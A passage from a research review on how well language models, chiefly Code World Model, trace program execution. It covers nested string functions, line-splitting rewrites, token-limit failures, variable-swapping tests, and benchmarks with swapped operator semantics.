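| 2 | 91% | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 83% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% | 79% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% | 76% |

The models became less reliable as function calls were nested more deeply. One likely reason is that the functions produce unusual text. For example, a function that puts hyphens between letters turns "qgjucy" into "q-g-j-u-c-y", so the next function receives a new set of tokens. Several of the functions also make the string longer.

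The comparison with other data types doesn't control for how much work each function does. Many of the non-string functions do very little, such as doubling a number or adding 1 to a set, while a function that alternates upper and lower case has to process every character. Five nested string functions can therefore involve dozens of small operations. Ten programs per data type is also a small sample, since a model that fails one time in ten would still get a perfect score about a third of the time. The direct test would be to train the same model on single characters or bytes. Rahmani recommends work in that direction but did not try it.

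### Rewriting programs to show hidden steps

A line of Python can contain several operations, and a trace shows the state only after the whole line. Rahmani wrote a tool that splits such lines without changing what the program does. For example, it turns this line

```
output.append((nums.count(n), n))
```

into these three:

```
t0 = nums.count(n)
t1 = (t0, n)
output.append(t1)
```

The tool also replaces some string operations with loops. To find the position of a letter, the new program makes a list of the characters and checks them one by one, instead of finding it in one step.

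He applied the tool only to programs the model had failed. CRUXEval accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, so the model solved about 43 of the 120 programs it had previously failed. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on HumanEval and by 3 to 5 points on nested string functions. These gains are probably the most the method can offer, because he did not rewrite the programs the model had already solved, where rewriting could have introduced new errors.

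The small gain on nested strings has several possible causes. The tool expands a search only when the target is a single character, so it would not help with the separator `-.`. To list a string's characters, the model must still spell out its tokens, so the original difficulty remains, although it now occurs in one visible step. Loops over long strings lengthen the trace, and some traces then exceed the length limit. The model also makes some errors because it doesn't know what a Python method does, and splitting a line cannot fix those.

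### Traces that run out of room

Six CRUXEval traces and about 30 HumanEval traces reached the token limit before the model gave an answer. On HumanEval, this was almost as common as a wrong answer. Typical causes were nested loops and loops over long strings.

The token limit was partly a choice made for the experiment, since Code World Model can accept 131,000 tokens. The paper gives the limit as 8,000 and Rahmani's blog post gives it as 32,000. A larger limit would let some of these traces finish.

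Other traces would never have finished. One function contains this loop:

```
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

The paper lists it as an infinite loop caused by a growing list. But `numbers[index:]` copies part of the list before the loop begins, so inserting items cannot extend the loop, and the benchmark records a normal answer. The model's trace seems to ignore the copy and continue with iterations that a real run would not contain. This is an execution error, although the experiment counts it as a trace that was too long.

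### Tracking five variables

For long runs, Rahmani used a test in which each line of a program rearranges the values of five variables. Python reads all the values on the right before it changes any on the left. A three-line example might run as follows:

| Line | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| `a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, e, d` | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
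| `a, b, c, d, e = c, a, b, d, e` | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| `a, b, c, d, e = e, d, c, b, a` | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The test programs had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 such lines, and the model had to get all five final values right. The programs had no loops, branches, strings or difficult arithmetic, so the only challenge was to apply the right lines in the right order.

Code World Model did well on short programs but failed completely on long ones. Its accuracy was 0% from 64 lines upwards according to Rahmani's post, and collapsed just beyond 64 lines according to the paper. GPT-5, which only had to give the final values, also got much worse as programs grew longer.

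At each step, the model predicts which line runs next and what values the variables have afterwards. Rahmani found that the model's first mistake was usually in predicting the line. In his example, `a`, `b` and `c` hold 6, 8 and 6, and the next line of the program is `a, b, c = b, a, c`. The model instead wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`, which appears nowhere in the program, and then gave the values 6, 6 and 8, which are correct for the line it wrote.

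He then repeated the test with teacher forcing, supplying the correct next line at every step so that the model had to predict only the values. Accuracy stayed at about 90% for programs of 128 lines. He concluded that the model can keep track of values over long runs but loses track of the program.

The paper says that the experiment supplied the correct lines, but the blog post says that it also supplied the correct values after each line, and this difference affects how strongly the result supports the conclusion. If the model worked from its own values throughout, 90% accuracy after 128 lines means that it got each update right about 99.9% of the time. If it received the correct values after each line, an early mistake could not affect the final answer, and the 90% would be weak evidence about long runs. The invented line is evidence for Rahmani's reading in either case, though he does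 not report what share of the errors began this way.

He also does not say why the model invents lines. It may have trouble finding its place, because the trace contains no line numbers and the model has to locate the next line from the text of the lines it has just written. Five variables can be rearranged in only 120 ways, so a program with 128 lines must contain repeats, and after a repeated line there are at least two possible places to continue. A program with eight random lines would contain a repeat only about a fifth of the time. This explanation would also fit the dynamic scratchpad's long run on the binary counter, a program with only a few different lines.

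### Skipped steps and mixed-up values in other models

General language models make similar errors, so the errors are not specific to Code World Model's trace format. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on numbered lists of simple calculations. Average accuracy fell from 63% for lists of 5 steps to 20% for lists of 95. Many failed answers left out steps or never reached a final result. Among models that showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. Part of the decline is probably due to harder arithmetic, because some of the lists multiply at every step and the numbers can become very long.

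In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a 128-bit code. Ordinary software did the arithmetic, but the model had to request 196 calculations in the right order and carry four large numbers from one to the next. On the hosting provider where the model did best, 21 of 105 runs produced the correct code, 13 produced a wrong one and 71 never finished.

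The failed runs contained both kinds of error. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48 of 64, which no successful run did. But the most common new error was in the step that rotates the four numbers, a small version of Rahmani's variable test. This model, at least, was also weak at rearranging values. The success rate collapsed when Pai and Xian stopped the model from seeing its own earlier reasoning at each turn. Moving that reasoning into the model's visible messages did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

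*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), another study of long procedures, found that models that could follow one action per turn failed completely when they received two at once. Letting them write down the state between the two actions recovered most of the lost performance but used more tokens. Rahmani's rewriting tool applies the same idea to code.

### A network that stores the arrangement itself

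Writing out the values after every line makes traces long. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues tested whether a network can manage with fewer values written out. They used the same variable-rearranging programs and inserted print statements that reveal part of the state.

Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer with 0.6 billion weights, learned to track simple swaps when it received a reminder after every command. Its accuracy fell quickly as the reminders became less frequent. When each line rearranged all five variables and the reminders were spaced further apart, it did not learn the task at all.

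They compared transformers with DeltaNet, a *linear* recurrent network, meaning one that updates its hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding new information. The matrix in DeltaNet is

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, k is a list of numbers of length 1 that the network chooses from the input, and β is a strength it also chooses. Suppose the state holds two values and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the matrix exchanges the two values exactly. With β = 1, it replaces both with their average, and the original values are lost. The usual version of DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it cannot make an exact exchange. A modified version allows β up to 2.

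Siems and colleagues trained both versions and a transformer, each with 280 million weights, on 15,000 programs of up to 64 commands. Only the modified DeltaNet learned the task reliably, and it also worked on longer programs with fewer reminders than in training. In the trained network, one component had β close to 2 most of the time. Reducing β in that component lowered accuracy, but reducing it in any other component of that layer made no difference.

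In real code, a model may not have the result of a random choice or a call to another system, so it has to keep probabilities for several possible states. When printed output rules out some of these states, the remaining probabilities must be scaled up to add to 1, and a linear recurrent network can't do this in its state update. Siems and colleagues constructed sequences in which the numbers in the state shrink exponentially as a result. Ordinary recurrent networks can avoid this, but they are slower to train.

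### Swapping plus and minus

All these tests keep the language's ordinary rules. Changing the rules shows whether a model follows the rules it is given or relies on the symbols' usual meanings. In *The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail*, Miceli Barone, Barez and colleagues ran an early version of this test by swapping the names of built-in Python functions. Models then failed to write correct code, and in some cases larger models were more confident in their wrong answers than smaller ones.

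Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues changed the language itself in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2026), first released in October 2025 as *PLSemanticsBench*. Their language, C\*, is a small version of C with whole-number variables, if-statements and while-loops. The prompt contains the program and a complete numbered list of rules. Under one rule, for example, when both sides of a + are numbers, the result is their sum. The rules come in two forms, a detailed one with 78 small steps and a coarser one called K, in which each rule does more.

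| Version of the rules | Meaning of the symbols | Example with x = 7 and y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | as in C | `x + y` gives 9 |
| Swapped | + subtracts, − adds, < means "greater than", and so on | `x + y` gives 5 |
| New symbols | letters from the old Caucasian Albanian script replace operators and keywords | x, the letter for addition, y gives 9 |

Before the main tests, the researchers checked whether the models could match rules to plain-English descriptions. Most did this almost perfectly under all three versions, so these models understood the notation.

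They tested 11 models, none of them Code World Model or another system built around traces. The table shows how often some of them predicted every final value correctly on short human-written programs, with a median length of 19 lines:

| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped | Swapped, K form | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 99% |
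| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 41% | 95% |
| QwQ, 32 billion weights | 93% | 98% | 7% | 71% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 32 billion weights | 84% | 95% | 3% | 21% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, writing out steps | 68% | 65% | 3% | 2% | 27% |

The columns with rules use the detailed form except where marked. Swapped symbols lowered scores far more than new ones. A new symbol has no familiar meaning to interfere, whereas a model that keeps treating + as addition will get almost every swapped program wrong, however carefully it executes. Writing out the steps did not help with swapped symbols. It raised the score of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights from 28% to 68% under the standard rules but lowered it from 6% to 4% under the swapped rules.

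The drop varied widely between models, and the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in early 2025, hardly fell. The drop also depended on how the researchers wrote the rules. QwQ scored 7% with one form and 71% with the other, whereas a model that simply could not set aside a symbol's usual meaning should have failed with both.

Scores were lower on longer programs even under the standard rules. On randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right under the standard rules and 39% under the swapped ones. QwQ got 15% and 0%.

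Another task required the full trace, including the rule number and the values of all variables at every step. Only four of the 11 models produced any completely correct traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best under the standard rules with 32%, although it had correctly predicted 99% of the final values for the same kind of program. Its score rose to 35% under both altered versions, so the changed meanings don't explain why the traces were hard.

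### A simpler test with newer models

The closest thing to a retest is *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), which comes from largely the same group. They asked models only whether a program runs without an error and, if not, which rule it breaks. They made five faulty copies of each of 491 valid programs, with errors such as dividing by zero or using a variable that doesn't exist. They tested open models of up to 32 billion weights, including the newer Ministral 3 family.

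On human-written programs, the strongest models scored 97% to 99% under the standard rules. Across all the models tested, the median drop was 19 points when symbols were swapped and 32 points when new symbols were used, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

The task's design probably explains the reversal. Swapping + and − seldom affects whether a program crashes, and swapping multiplication and division does so only for the programs that divide by zero, one-sixth of the test. A model that ignored the swap would therefore lose about 17 points, close to the 20 or so that the strongest models lost. New symbols also disguise the keywords `break` and `continue`, and misplaced keywords account for two of the five kinds of error.

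Some of the wrong answers were close. DeepSeek-Qwen, for example, correctly explained that one program takes a remainder after division by zero, but was marked wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

### Learned rules, familiar code or the format of the text

Code World Model's behaviour on single steps suggests that it has learned many of Python's rules. It applied an invented line correctly and ran 70 random combinations of simple functions without a mistake. Remembering similar programs would not help much with either task.

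The swapped-symbol results are weaker evidence against models learning a language's rules than the study's title suggests. A model that had learned the rules of C perfectly would also have learned that + means addition. The test measures whether a model can replace the usual rules with others it reads in the prompt, which is a different skill from following the usual ones. Unusual programs that follow the usual rules are a better test of whether a model relies on familiar code. Models scored much lower on the randomly generated programs, which are unusual in this sense, but those programs were also about 40 times as long as the human-written ones, so length may account for much of the drop.

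The format of the text is a good explanation for the misplaced separator and for traces that hit the token limit, but not for the trouble with new symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues checked this by replacing the Caucasian Albanian letters, which take several tokens each, with single-token symbols. GPT-4o-mini, writing out its steps, scored 19.3% with the single-token symbols and 21.8% with the original letters. They ran this check only on GPT-4o-mini, which was already among the weaker models.
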